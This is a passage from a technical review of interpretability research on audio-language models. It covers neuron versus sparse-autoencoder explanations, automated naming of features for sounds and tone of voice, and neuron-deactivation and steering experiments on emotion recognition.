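Training for transcription is the explanation with the weakest support. Batra and colleagues' contrast between CLAP-HTSAT and the speech encoders seems to favour it, but HuBERT's vowel features are spread out too, even though it never learned from transcripts. If transcription were the cause, we would also expect compact features for the sounds that matter for transcription and spread-out features for the voice. A fair test would be to train the same network twice on the same recordings, once to transcribe them and once to describe the voice.

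### Whether single neurons are good enough

In late 2026, several researchers questioned whether SAEs are needed at all. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an older image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata reports that 99–100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret in networks with improved designs but the same size and training data. He extends the argument to language models and calls it a working hypothesis.

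The neurons here are the hidden units of the feed-forward blocks, not the coordinates of the hidden state. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main function. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), argues that neurons are sparse, predictable, and possible to describe concisely.

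*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, published by Anthropic) examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, adds the name "John" in response to both a question about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel, so it looks polysemantic only when judged by what activates it. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

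Even if each neuron is understandable, a model may use too many at once for a person to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 text models need per token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

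Nobody appears to have repeated these tests on an audio-language model. The closest check on speech is an older and much smaller study, Sadov's *Feature Discovery in Audio Models* (November 2024), which examined neurons in the smallest Whisper encoder. Many neurons corresponded well to speech sounds, but some looked polysemantic. One responded most strongly to "j" and more weakly to similar sounds such as "sh" and "ch". Another had both its highest and its lowest values at "m" sounds, which Sadov took as evidence against a simple linear code.

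Whisper's activation function, GELU, may explain the second case. GELU turns a strongly negative input into almost 0 and a mildly negative one into a value as low as −0.17, but leaves a large positive one almost unchanged. A neuron whose input rises smoothly as an "m" begins will therefore dip below zero before it climbs, and dip again as the sound ends. Sadov observed such dips on both sides of a positive peak in the "j" neuron. If the "m" neuron behaves the same way, it could have a single role, with the dips occurring where the sound starts and ends.

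Shone and Dunlap's method would be harder to apply to tone of voice. It describes a neuron's output by the words the neuron makes more likely, so it has the same limits as the logit lens. It doesn't apply directly to a speech encoder. In the language model, it might reveal a neuron that promotes "angry" but probably not one that responds to a breathy onset. For such neurons, researchers would still have to compare activations on matched recordings, as they would for SAE features.

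## Naming the features

The features of an SAE are numbered but not named. Feature 6,106 could respond to whispering, to the sound "s" or to the hiss of one actor's microphone, and researchers can't tell which from the training. An SAE on Qwen2-Audio can easily have 32,768 features, too many to check by ear, so researchers try to automate the naming.

### The recipe from text and images

The usual method comes from work on text. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had one language model describe what activates the neurons of another. A researcher collects the passages in which a feature is most active, marks the words that activate it, and asks a language model what the marked words have in common. To test the proposed name, the researcher gives it to a model with a shuffled set of new passages and asks the model to pick out the ones that activate the feature. Methods for image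 models do much the same with pictures. FALCON also compares the images that activate a feature most with those that activate it least, and discards any concept that appears in both groups.

Automatic naming only works if the explainer, the model that proposes the name, can detect the property the feature responds to. An explainer for text receives the same words as the model under study, so it misses little. But an explainer for audio that can't detect breathiness may misname a feature for breathy voices. If the four recordings that activate the feature most strongly all happen to have female speakers, the explainer may call it "a woman speaking", which fits every recording but isn't what the feature responds to.

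CosyVoice3, a text-to-speech system, allows a direct comparison of text and sound because its language model handles written text and speech codes in one sequence. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Pro name each of CosyVoice3's SAE features from the feature's five strongest examples, given as marked text, one-second clips, or both. Gemini then rated how well the name fitted weaker examples of the feature, mixed with examples from other features. At layer 20, the AUC of these ratings was 0.921 for text features, 0.653 for audio features and 0.558 for features that respond to both, where guessing gives 0.5.

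Part of this gap may come from the features themselves. Many text features are easy to describe because they respond to a single word, such as "British". Koriagin and colleagues also warn that because Gemini both wrote and scored the names, its errors could inflate the results. Its errors could also lower them. If Gemini can't detect breathiness, it will score even a correct name for a breathiness feature at about 0.5. Names for obvious vocal events scored higher, with 1.0 for a feature named as screaming, shouting and heavy breathing, and 0.75 for laughter.

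### Audio Network Dissection

Wu, Lin and Weng (2024), in *AND*, had already adapted the recipe to classifiers of environmental sounds. Their method, Audio Network Dissection, names neurons rather than SAE features. SALMONN, an audio-language model, captions every recording in the ESC-50 collection. For each neuron, Llama 2 writes one summary of the captions for the recordings that activate it most and another for those that activate it least. The method then deletes every point in the first summary that closely resembles a point in the second. For instance, if none of the recordings contains noise, both summaries may mention clear sound, so the method deletes that point.

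How much this filter would help with voices depends on which recordings rank lowest. If the recordings that activate an anger neuron least are of rain and engines, the filter keeps the description "a person is speaking". It would remove that description if the lowest-ranked recordings were calm versions of the same sentences, and the remaining descriptions should then be about delivery.

Each neuron in a classifier's output layer corresponds to a known class, so these neurons are a useful test. Comparing the captions with the class names correctly identified all 50 neurons in a classifier called AST, and 58% in BEATs with only its last layer trained on ESC-50. Hidden neurons have no known meaning, so Wu and colleagues rated the descriptions of 120 of them by listening, giving an average of 3.49 out of 5. They did the rating themselves because descriptions from crowdworkers had turned out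 to be poor.

### How AR&D works

Faisal and colleagues applied the recipe to the language model inside Qwen2-Audio. Their pipeline, Audio Retrieve and Describe, has six steps:

1. Train a TopK SAE on the hidden states after layer 5, 16 or 26, with at most 250 active features per position. The main version uses layer 26 and has 32,768 features, eight times the size of the hidden state.
2. Run about 118,000 recordings through the model and the SAE. About 108,000 come from WavCaps, a general collection of sounds, and 10,039 are acted speech from IEMOCAP.
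3. For each feature, score how well every recording represents it, and keep the four highest-scoring and four lowest-scoring recordings.
4. Use those eight recordings to compute a monosemanticity score, and keep the 5,000 features with the highest scores.
5. Have an audio-language model, SeaLLM-Audio-7B, write a detailed caption for each of the four highest-scoring recordings.
6. Have a text model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, describe the sound-related concept that the four captions share.

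The representativeness score in step 3 is the feature's mean activation multiplied by its coverage, the share of positions at which it is active. For a recording with $T$ positions and activations $z_1, \dots, z_T$,

$$r = \mu \cdot c, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t, \qquad c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[z_t > 0].$$

An earlier method for images ranked examples by the mean alone. Ranking this way can be misleading for audio because one position covers only about 40 milliseconds. The table compares two recordings of ten positions each.

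| Activations | Mean | Coverage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One spike of 8, otherwise 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Eight positions at 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

Ranking by the mean puts the spike first, while ranking by the product reverses the order. The spike might be a click that activates the feature by accident, whereas a feature for whispering should respond steadily throughout the whisper.

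The same formula penalises brief vocal events. If a feature has strength $a$ at a share $c$ of the positions and is zero elsewhere, then $\mu = ac$ and $r = ac^2$. A half-second laugh in a ten-second recording has $c = 0.05$, so it would have to activate the feature 400 times as strongly as a hum that lasts the whole recording to get the same score. A laughter feature that also responds faintly to humming could therefore get a name that describes humming, unless the collection includes recordings that are mostly laughter.

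The monosemanticity score in step 4 relies on CLAP, a model that converts sounds and written descriptions into vectors so that matching pairs lie close together. The score is

$$m = \frac{E_H - E_L}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}} + \varepsilon},$$

where $E_H$ is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of the four highest-scoring recordings, $E_L$ is the same for the four lowest, $\sigma_{\text{pooled}}$ measures the spread in the two groups, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With $E_H = 0.8$, $E_L = 0.3$ and a spread of 0.1, the score is about 5.

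A feature scores well if its strongest recordings resemble one another and its weakest don't, but the score counts only resemblances that CLAP can detect. In *VoiceNet*, Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) tested seven CLAP-type models on real speech that psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions, and every model's correlation with the experts' ratings was below 0.1. The models did somewhat better on the acted emotions of CREMA-D, where six of the seven were right 33–37% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. Because CLAP detects tone so poorly, it may rate four angry recordings as similar mainly because they all contain speech. A feature for anger could then get much the same score as a feature for speech in general.

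### What AR&D's results support

Faisal and colleagues scored the names by comparing them with labels from the test set of FSD50K, a collection of sound events. They counted a name and a label as a match when their CLAP similarity was above 0.7. The table shows the results at layer 26.

| Method | F1 | Highest monosemanticity score |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations, no SAE | 0.08 | 1.14 |
| SAE, random recordings | 0.15 | 2.13 |
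| SAE, mean activation only | 0.42 | 4.76 |
| SAE, coverage only | 0.45 | 5.28 |
| SAE, mean × coverage | 0.60 | 9.33 |

Combining mean and coverage raises the F1 to 0.60, from 0.42 for the image-style score. The first row shows that single coordinates of the hidden state are hard to name. This doesn't contradict Cammarata's argument, which is about feed-forward neurons. FSD50K has labels for a few vocal events such as laughter, but not for anger or rising intonation. So the F1 of 0.60 is evidence only about naming sound events, and the claim about tone of voice needs other evidence.

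The monosemanticity scores are also inconsistent between two tables. In the main results, layers 5, 16 and 26 score 9.17, 9.31 and 9.33. In a later comparison of SAE sizes, those same three scores are all for layer 26, with four, eight and sixteen times as many features as the hidden state has dimensions. Layers 5 and 16 score only 7.01 and 7.85 there at the standard size. One table presumably contains a copying error. The SAE features score far above the original activations in both tables, but only the second shows a clear rise with depth.

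Expert listeners rated 50 randomly chosen names at 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.13 for names based on the original activations. They judged how well each name fitted the feature's most representative recordings, so "a man speaking" would deserve a high mark for four recordings of angry men, even if the feature stood for anger. In a harder test, listeners would use the name to predict which new recordings activate the feature. Faisal and colleagues give no separate rating for names that concern the voice.

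Their steering experiment is more relevant to tone of voice. They set a feature linked to an emotion or gender to a fixed value, decoded the result and let the model continue. Sensitivity is the share of recordings for which the model's answer changed to the target emotion or gender.

| Intended change | SAE features | Original activations |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral to happy | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Sad to happy | 0.68 | 0.08 |
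| Happy to angry | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Female to male | 0.61 | 0.09 |

So the features can change what Qwen2-Audio answers about a speaker's emotion, but a feature at layer 26 may represent the answer "happy" rather than a happy voice. In the logit lens results, layer 26 is close to where Qwen2-Audio selects an emotion, and increasing a feature for the word could produce "happy" regardless of the recording. The emotional recordings came from IEMOCAP, where wording varies with emotion, so the feature may also have responded to cheerful words. Faisal and colleagues also used IEMOCAP to train the SAE and find the features, which makes a good result on that dataset easier to get.

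The paper reports no check on whether the steered model could still transcribe the speech correctly. If the emotion label changed but the transcript did not, the steering would at least have left the model's handling of the words intact. A transcript that broke down or filled with happy words would mean the feature was not specific to tone.

AR&D seems to be the first published pipeline for naming SAE features in an audio-language model. Faisal and colleagues call it the first mechanistic interpretability framework for such models, but that claim is too broad. *AudioLens* had already applied the logit lens to Qwen2-Audio in 2025, and other researchers had already looked for neurons sensitive to emotion in audio-language models.

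### Whether the explainer can detect tone

Captioning worked only partly when Aparin and colleagues used it to name their features for Whisper and HuBERT. They joined the moments when a feature was active into two-second chunks, had a captioning model describe each chunk, and had GPT-4o mini combine the descriptions. The names were believable for non-speech sounds, such as "birds chirping" and "guitar playing", but a feature for the sound "ba" was named "a man is speaking".

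They blame the captioning model, which was trained mainly on music and general sounds. The chunks add to the problem because both encoders produce 50 frames per second, so a two-second chunk contains 100 frames, possibly from dozens of places. For a vowel feature, the chunk strings together different people making the same isolated sound, which the captioning model may mistake for a conversation. Cutting and joining frames would also destroy a rising pitch, so a better captioning model wouldn't be enough to name an intonation feature.

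A more general test of explainers is whether audio models can judge basic properties of sound. *SonicBench* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 systems on 12 such properties. For each property, 100 questions were about a single clip (is the pitch high or low?) and 100 were about how two clips compared. The differences were well above the smallest that people notice. The table shows accuracy in per cent, where guessing gives 50. The human figures come from three listeners who answered a tenth of the questions.

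| | Pitch | Loudness | Tempo | All 12 properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human listeners | 93 | 87 | 87 | 91 |
| SALMONN | 50 | 52 | 51 | 50 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 48 | 48 | 53 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 71 | 75 | 52 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77 | 63 | 59 | 67 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 87 | 75 | 65 | 72 |

SALMONN, which generated the captions for Audio Network Dissection, performed no better than chance at judging pitch or loudness. But "high-pitched" and "loud" were among the most common adjectives in the descriptions built from those captions. SALMONN may have inferred them from the source of the sound, since sirens, for example, are usually loud. That inference does not work for tone of voice, because the same person can say the same words at a different pitch.

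A model may register a sound and still answer a question about it wrongly. *VocalGrad* (2026) points out that many audio benchmarks also require other skills, such as reasoning across segments or giving timestamps. Sun and colleagues trained small probes on the audio encoders of eight of the models. The probes averaged at least 60% for every encoder and usually beat the complete model. For naming, though, it hardly matters whether the model registered the sound, because an explainer is only useful if it can put the property into words.

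The models' difficulty with comparisons also makes features harder to name, since the explainer's task is largely to find what the strongest recordings share and the weakest lack. The human listeners judged pitch correctly in 87% of single clips and 100% of comparisons, whereas Qwen3-Omni's accuracy fell from 90% on single clips to 83% on comparisons.

The strongest models do better in newer results. When Li and colleagues played models exaggerated acoustic differences, Gemini models and Qwen3-Omni were right 72–100% of the time for most properties. Finer judgements are still difficult. *PitchBench* (2026), a set of 28 tasks ranging from single tones to several notes at once, finds pitch perception in audio-language models "highly unreliable" and well below that of dedicated methods. A pipeline like AR&D would probably work better today with a stronger explainer, at least for features that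 track large differences in pitch or loudness. But the models that did well in Li and colleagues' tests still couldn't use those cues to recognise pain, so they might name a feature "high voice" without recognising what it conveys.

### Captioners trained on vocal style

Another option is to train the explainer to describe voices. Chandra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models*, fine-tuned SALMONN on 2,700 hours of speech with six kinds of caption per recording, including separate ones for emotion and for the speaker's usual voice. Three language models then compared the captions with stored information about each recording, such as pitch, speaking rate, accent and emotion. They scored how well this information supported each caption (groundedness, 1 to 10) and how much invented detail the caption contained (0 to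 10).

| Captioner | Groundedness | Invented detail | Groundedness on a new corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 3.62 | 7.00 | 4.62 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 5.75 | 3.86 | 4.40 |
| MOSS-Audio | 6.32 | 5.50 | 6.70 |
| SALMONN | 4.68 | 4.66 | 6.28 |
| SALMONN after style training | 7.35 | 4.04 | 6.30 |

The judges did not hear the audio, but 13 people who did agreed with them on 85.9% of 100 pairs of captions. Style training brought no gain in groundedness on podcasts and YouTube recordings from outside the training collection (last column). The fine-tuned model may have partly learned which descriptions are typical of its training corpus. The stored information for the new recordings was also sparser, which could have hidden a real improvement.

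Models that follow instructions do not necessarily describe the voice accurately either. Audio-Flamingo-3 scored 8.21 out of 10 for describing the aspect of the voice that the prompt asked about, but only 3.88 for groundedness. If a researcher asks such a model to ignore the words and describe the delivery, the caption will be about delivery, but much of it may be made up.

Consistency also matters, because the text model in step 6 can only find what the captions have in common. Chandra and colleagues tested whether captions of two recordings by the same person were more alike than captions of different people. For Qwen2-Audio they weren't (AUC 0.50). Style-trained SALMONN scored 0.88 on the familiar corpora and 0.80 on a new one, but the version without style training scored 0.85 and 0.75.

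The way people make training captions limits what a captioner can learn. Chandra and colleagues had a language model write theirs from existing tags and other stored information. *Towards Fine-Grained and Multi-Granular Contrastive Language-Speech Pre-training* (2026) argues that such pipelines compress continuous cues into a limited set of tags. If the only relevant tag is "whispered", for example, a captioner cannot learn about slight breathiness. The paper instead has a model describe the recording directly, then checks the description with specialised tools. *AffectSpeech* (Qi, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides recordings of human speech with descriptions of emotion, intensity, prosody and the most prominent parts of the sentence. These descriptions also cover the meaning of the words, which an explainer for tone should leave out. Otherwise the text model might name an anger feature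 after a topic that angry speakers happened to discuss.

AR&D's monosemanticity score could improve in a similar way. Schuhmann and colleagues trained two CLAP-type models on detailed descriptions of voices. The larger one's scores correlated at 0.37 with the experts' emotion ratings, and it reached 51% accuracy on CREMA-D. Substituting it for CLAP would be a simple experiment, but nobody appears to have tried it, or to have used any of the new captioners to name features.

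### Naming without captions

A researcher with labelled recordings can search for the feature that best matches each label. Aparin and colleagues did this with 1,000 samples of speech and other sounds. For each feature, they tried a series of thresholds, measured how well activation above the threshold predicted the label, and counted an F1 above 0.5 as a match. The best feature they report for whispering, in layer 4 of HuBERT, reached 0.6. A feature would get that score if it were active in 60 of 100 whispered samples and in 40 samples without whispering. They also found features for laughter, sighing and sneezing, but none that reliably matched breathing.

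These scores are probably a little optimistic, because choosing the best of 6,144 features and many thresholds on the same samples favors chance matches. The method also can't find properties that aren't on the list of labels. Its main advantage is that it doesn't need a model to describe the sound, so it is a good choice for whispering or anger when matched recordings exist.

The choice of comparison recordings matters just as much here. Koriagin and colleagues trained probes on the SAE features of CosyVoice3 to tell emotional from neutral speech, then kept only the feature with the largest weight. At the best layers, that feature reached an average AUC of 0.93 across four emotions. But the emotional clips came from ESD, an acted corpus, and the neutral ones from Emilia, so the feature may have been detecting studio recording conditions rather than emotion. ESD has neutral versions of the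 same sentences by the same speakers, which would have made a fairer comparison.

Aparin and colleagues also averaged the spectrograms of one-second clips around each strong activation, to bring out what the clips had in common. In layer 11 of HuBERT, this revealed one feature for the beginning of speech and another for the end. The method works here because silence followed by energy looks similar for every speaker. It would blur a rising pitch, which may start at 100 vibrations per second in one voice and 220 in another. Averaging pitch curves, measured relative to each speaker's normal pitch, would suit intonation better.

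Researchers can compare features directly with software measurements of properties such as pitch and loudness. When Paek and colleagues did this for audio compression models, their probes identified the correct loudness level out of 20 in 56–63% of cases for EnCodec and 17–49% for the two other models. Correlating each feature separately with pitch could suggest the name "high voice" without a captioner. But it would not show whether the feature represents pitch itself or an emotion that raises it, and there is no simple measurement for sarcasm.

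Listening remains the final check, but people are an imperfect reference for subtle properties. The experts in the study by Schuhmann and colleagues agreed only slightly better than chance on which of 40 emotions were present (a kappa of 0.086, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). On 57 aspects of speaking style, such as vocal tension and breathiness, raters agreed no better than chance. Some of the disagreement arose because the distinctions were fine and raters judged one short clip at a time, without context.

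Listeners would probably do better with pairs, since they compared pitch reliably in the tests by Sun and colleagues. They could hear two deliveries of the same sentence, one that activates the feature strongly and one that doesn't, and describe the difference. An explainer model could receive the same pairs with written measurements of pitch, loudness and tempo. It might then propose "higher and more variable pitch" without having to detect the difference in the sound.

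## Changing neurons and directions to test their effect

If a feature is named correctly, researchers know which recordings activate it, but the model might recognise anger just as well without that feature. To test whether the model relies on a feature, researchers change it while the model runs and check whether the answer changes. Faisal and colleagues did this with AR&D's features in February 2026. A month earlier, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman had switched off and amplified groups of neurons in three audio-language models (*Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, 2026).

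### Five kinds of edit

Deactivation sets chosen neurons to zero. If $g_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$ and $S$ is the chosen set, the edited activations are

$$\tilde g_n = 0 \ \text{ for } n \in S, \qquad \tilde g_n = g_n \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

If changing a set of neurons lowers accuracy on angry speech but not on other emotions, the model was relying on those neurons to answer "angry". If accuracy stays the same, the neurons may still encode anger, because other neurons may encode it too.

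Scaling multiplies the same neurons by a constant:

$$\tilde g_n = (1+\alpha)\,g_n \ \text{ for } n \in S.$$

It tests whether more activity pushes the answer towards the emotion, but it can't switch on a neuron that a recording leaves at zero.

Direction injection adds a vector to the whole hidden state:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha d, \qquad d = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-},$$

where $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$ are the average hidden states for, say, happy and sad recordings. If the answer shifts towards "happy" as $\alpha$ grows, the later layers respond to movement along $d$. A large $\alpha$ can push the state further than any recording would, though, so the shift doesn't show that the model normally uses $d$. The longer vector might also have an effect of its own. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *EmoSteer-TTS*, who steer text-to-speech models, prevent this by multiplying the edited state by $\lVert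 h\rVert / \lVert h+\alpha d\rVert$, which restores its original length. They also use directions to erase an emotion, by subtracting the part of the state that lies along its direction.

Activation patching replaces the state in recording $B$ with the one from recording $A$:

$$h_B \leftarrow h_A.$$

The inserted state is one the model produced when processing another recording, so patching avoids the problem of unnatural values. However, the patch carries over every difference between the recordings that has reached that position, including any difference in loudness.

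SAE clamping changes a few sparse features and leaves the rest alone:

$$\tilde f_j = f_j + \alpha\,(\mu_j^{+} - \mu_j^{-}) \ \text{ for } j \in S, \qquad \tilde h = W_{\text{dec}}\,\tilde f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\mu_j^{+}$ and $\mu_j^{-}$ are the average activations of feature $j$ in the two classes. If the answer changes, a small set of features is enough to change it. The decoded state also includes the SAE's reconstruction error, which can change the answer even at $\alpha = 0$.

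A feature that represents the answer "angry" rather than an angry voice could pass all five tests. The conclusions a researcher can draw about the voice from these edits therefore depend on how they chose the neurons or features and which recordings they used.

### Finding neurons for one emotion

Zhao and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio-Flamingo-3 on three emotion corpora: IEMOCAP, MSP-Podcast and MELD (dialogue from *Friends*). Each question listed five emotions as numbered options, and the model had to reply with a number. The order of the options varied between questions so that a neuron that merely promoted "3" wouldn't be mistaken for an anger neuron.

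The neurons are the hidden units of the language model's feed-forward blocks. Each multiplies two numbers, a gate and a value. Zhao and colleagues recorded how often the gate was above zero for each emotion, using only recordings that the model had labelled correctly. Suppose a neuron's gate is above zero at 60% of positions for anger, 50% for joy, and 30% for each of three other emotions, an average of 40%. The four selection rules score it as follows.

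| Rule | How it scores a neuron for anger | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probability | How often the gate is above zero for anger | 0.60 |
| Entropy | How evenly the activity spreads over the emotions (lower is better) | 1.56, maximum 1.61 |
| Mean difference | Distance between the anger value and the average | 0.20 |
| Contrast | Highest value minus the second highest | 0.10 |

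The first rule favours neurons that are active nearly all the time, whatever the emotion. A neuron active 99% of the time for each of the five emotions would score 0.99 under this rule and zero under the last two. The entropy rule, by contrast, can favour neurons that are almost never active. It gives a perfect score to a neuron that is active at one position in a thousand for anger and never for the other emotions, although such a neuron can hardly affect most answers.

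For each emotion, Zhao and colleagues deactivated the top 0.5% of neurons, then measured accuracy on recordings of the same emotion (the self-effect) and of the other four (the cross-effect). A language model of this size has roughly half a million such neurons, so each set contains more than 2,000. The table gives changes in percentage points, averaged over the three corpora.

| Model | Rule | Self-effect | Cross-effect | Gap |
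|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Contrast | −13.50 | +1.75 | −15.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Activation probability | −7.62 | −7.33 | −0.29 |
| Kimi-Audio | Contrast | −11.65 | +0.44 | −12.09 |
| Kimi-Audio | Activation probability | +0.27 | −0.55 | +0.83 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | Contrast | −14.63 | +0.70 | −15.33 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | Activation probability | −34.62 | −35.30 | +0.68 |

The self–cross gap is the self-effect minus the cross-effect. For Qwen2.5-Omni with the contrast rule, it is −13.50 − 1.75 = −15.25 points. The mean-difference rule gave gaps of −12 to −13 points. Random sets of the same size changed accuracy by about half a point.

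The self-effect is not enough because an edit can produce a large one by damaging the model's ability to do the task at all, as happened in the last row. Deactivating these neurons lowered Audio-Flamingo-3's score on the chosen emotion by 34.62 points, more than twice the drop under the contrast rule, but it also lowered the score on the other emotions by 35.30 points. The unedited model averaged about 54% on the three corpora, so a loss of 35 points takes it to about 19%, roughly what guessing among five options would give.

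### What the gap leaves open

The small positive cross-effects suggest what the selected neurons do. Each test set has equal numbers of the five emotions, so for Qwen2.5-Omni the average change over all recordings is

$$\frac{-13.50 + 4 \times 1.75}{5} = -1.3 \text{ points}.$$

The model thus became only slightly worse at recognising emotion overall. This would fit the possibility that deactivating the anger neurons makes the model answer "anger" less often. It would then identify fewer angry recordings correctly, but also wrongly label fewer of the others as angry.

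Amplifying the neurons had the opposite effect. With the contrast rule, accuracy on the chosen emotion rose by 2.73 points in Qwen2.5-Omni, 1.94 in Kimi-Audio and 3.35 in Audio-Flamingo-3. In Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy on the other four emotions fell by an average of 0.60 points each, so average accuracy across all five rose by 0.07. Amplifying the neurons for all five emotions at once, at the highest strength tested, raised Audio-Flamingo-3's average accuracy by 1.0 point and lowered Kimi-Audio's by 3.2. We would expect larger gains if these neurons helped the models perceive emotion and were only too weak.

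Adding a direction for the task of recognising emotion has worked better. In *Steering Speech-Language Models*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) contrasted the hidden states for an instruction to recognise emotion with those for other instructions about the same recordings, so the difference captured the task and no particular emotion. Adding it raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on IEMOCAP from 70.0% to 74.2%, and Phi-4-multimodal's from 44.0% to 45.8%. The models and questions differ from those of Zhao and colleagues, so the effect sizes aren't directly comparable. But it seems that reinforcing the task can improve recognition, while reinforcing one emotion mostly shifts answers from one emotion to another.

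I think the larger problem is that none of the three corpora matches the words across emotions. Chen, Guo and colleagues found that on two of them, a model could do about as well from the transcript as from the recording. Zhao and colleagues selected their neurons from recordings that the model labeled correctly. Those may often be the recordings whose words reveal the emotion, so some of the neurons may respond to angry words.

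Neurons selected on one corpus usually still had their strongest effect on the same emotion in another. Zhao and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5-Omni in all six directions between the three corpora. Transfer was uneven, and least stable for neutral speech. The result makes it unlikely that the neurons respond only to the microphones used for one corpus. But neurons for angry words, or for the concept of anger, should transfer too, so the result doesn't show whether the neurons respond to voice or to words. The size of the effect also varied widely between corpora, even when neurons were selected and tested on the same corpus. In Qwen2.5-Omni, deactivation lowered the score by 19.6 points on the scripted dialogue of MELD and by 7.4 on the natural speech of MSP-Podcast.

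The selected neurons cluster in layer 0, layers 6–8 and layers 19–22. Deactivating these groups separately would be useful, because neurons in the early layers could be responding to the sound while those in the late layers could be preparing the answer.

### Pushing the answer along a direction

Peng and Nuchged (August 2026) used matched recordings for most of their tests, so that angry words could not be mistaken for an angry tone. They found that models often represent a vocal cue but underuse it. They then edited the hidden state at the answer position to test whether the cue could influence the answer. They made the edit at the layer where the logit lens worked best, which was layer 26 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Omni.

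Three of the four models had five contrasts each. DeSTA2.5-Audio had only three because it had trained on CREMA-D. The table shows how much the log-odds of the first-named answer rose with each unit of $\alpha$.

| Contrast | Qwen2.5-Omni | Phi-4-multimodal | Audio-Flamingo-3 | DeSTA2.5-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question over statement, IViE | 1.34 | 1.84 | 2.26 | 0.29 |
| Happy over sad, CREMA-D | 1.76 | 0.64 | 3.20 | – |
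| Angry over neutral, CREMA-D | 2.01 | 0.48 | 2.57 | – |
| Happy over sad, VESUS | 0.95 | 0.47 | 2.04 | 1.83 |
| Angry over neutral, VESUS | 1.09 | 0.31 | 2.80 | 2.92 |

All eighteen slopes are positive, with 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, so the models respond to the direction. A slope of 2.01 means that adding $d$ once multiplies the odds of "angry" by about $e^{2.01} \approx 7.5$. In Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-multimodal, where Peng and Nuchged measured the size of the edit, adding $d$ once moved the state by 8–19% of its usual length, so the edit needn't be very large to have an effect.

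Patching gave similar results. All 36 shifts had the predicted sign, ranging from about 0.4 in Phi-4-multimodal to 8.75 in Audio-Flamingo-3. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two layers before the end, the state at the answer position already contains most of what determines the answer. Replacing that state is nearly the same as copying the other recording's answer, so the size of the shift mainly reflects how differently the unedited model answers the two recordings.

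Since $d$ is the average difference between the states for questions and statements, adding it once should have about the same effect as swapping those states, provided the model responds roughly linearly. The two effects are similar in Qwen2.5-Omni (1.34 against 1.15 on the intonation test), but in DeSTA2.5-Audio, patching a question into a statement raised the log-odds by 7.15, about 25 times the slope of 0.29. DeSTA2.5-Audio's response may be far from linear, or some difference between the two procedures may matter. Until the cause is known, I wouldn't rely on either number to show how that model handles intonation.

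### Why perfect recall is not recovered understanding

With a large enough $\alpha$, the models correctly labelled recordings they had previously got wrong. On CREMA-D, Qwen2.5-Omni correctly labelled 36.6% of angry recordings without the edit, 75.9% at $\alpha = 1$ and 100% at $\alpha = 2$. Recall reached 100% in fifteen of the eighteen combinations.

But the same vector goes into every recording, angry or not. The invented example below gives the log-odds of "angry" over "neutral" for four recordings. The model answers "angry" when the log-odds are above zero.

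| Recording | No edit | Edit adds 1.75 | Edit adds 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry 1 | −0.5 | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| Angry 2 | −1.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Neutral 1 | −2.0 | −0.25 | 2.0 |
| Neutral 2 | −3.0 | −1.25 | 1.0 |
| Recall on angry speech | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on all four | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Both edits bring recall to 100%. The smaller edit corrects a bias towards "neutral", and the edited model tells the recordings apart. The larger edit makes the model answer "angry" every time, which is no better than answering "neutral" every time. Neither edit changes the order of the four recordings, so neither improves the model's ability to distinguish the two voices.

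Peng and Nuchged acknowledge that, at the strengths needed for full recall, some recordings of the other class also cross the boundary. They describe the result as a directional bias rather than a selective recovery of the right answer. Their sweeps give recall for only one side of each contrast, so they can't show whether some intermediate strength works like the middle column. One may well do so in some cases. Qwen2.5-Omni correctly identified only 13.8% of questions, although the logit lens ranked questions above statements fairly well (an AUC of 0.83), and a model like that should benefit from a modest push. The false-alarm rate at each $\alpha$ would show whether it does.

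### A few dozen sparse features

Peng and Nuchged then asked whether a small number of SAE features could replace the whole direction. They trained one SAE per model, with eight times as many features as the hidden state has dimensions and 64 active at a time. SAEs trained only on audiobooks reconstructed the emotional recordings of VESUS worse than a constant guess (a negative $R^2$). SAEs retrained on several corpora reached an $R^2$ of 0.83–0.88 at the answer position.

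To rank the features, they estimated each one's contribution to the answer as

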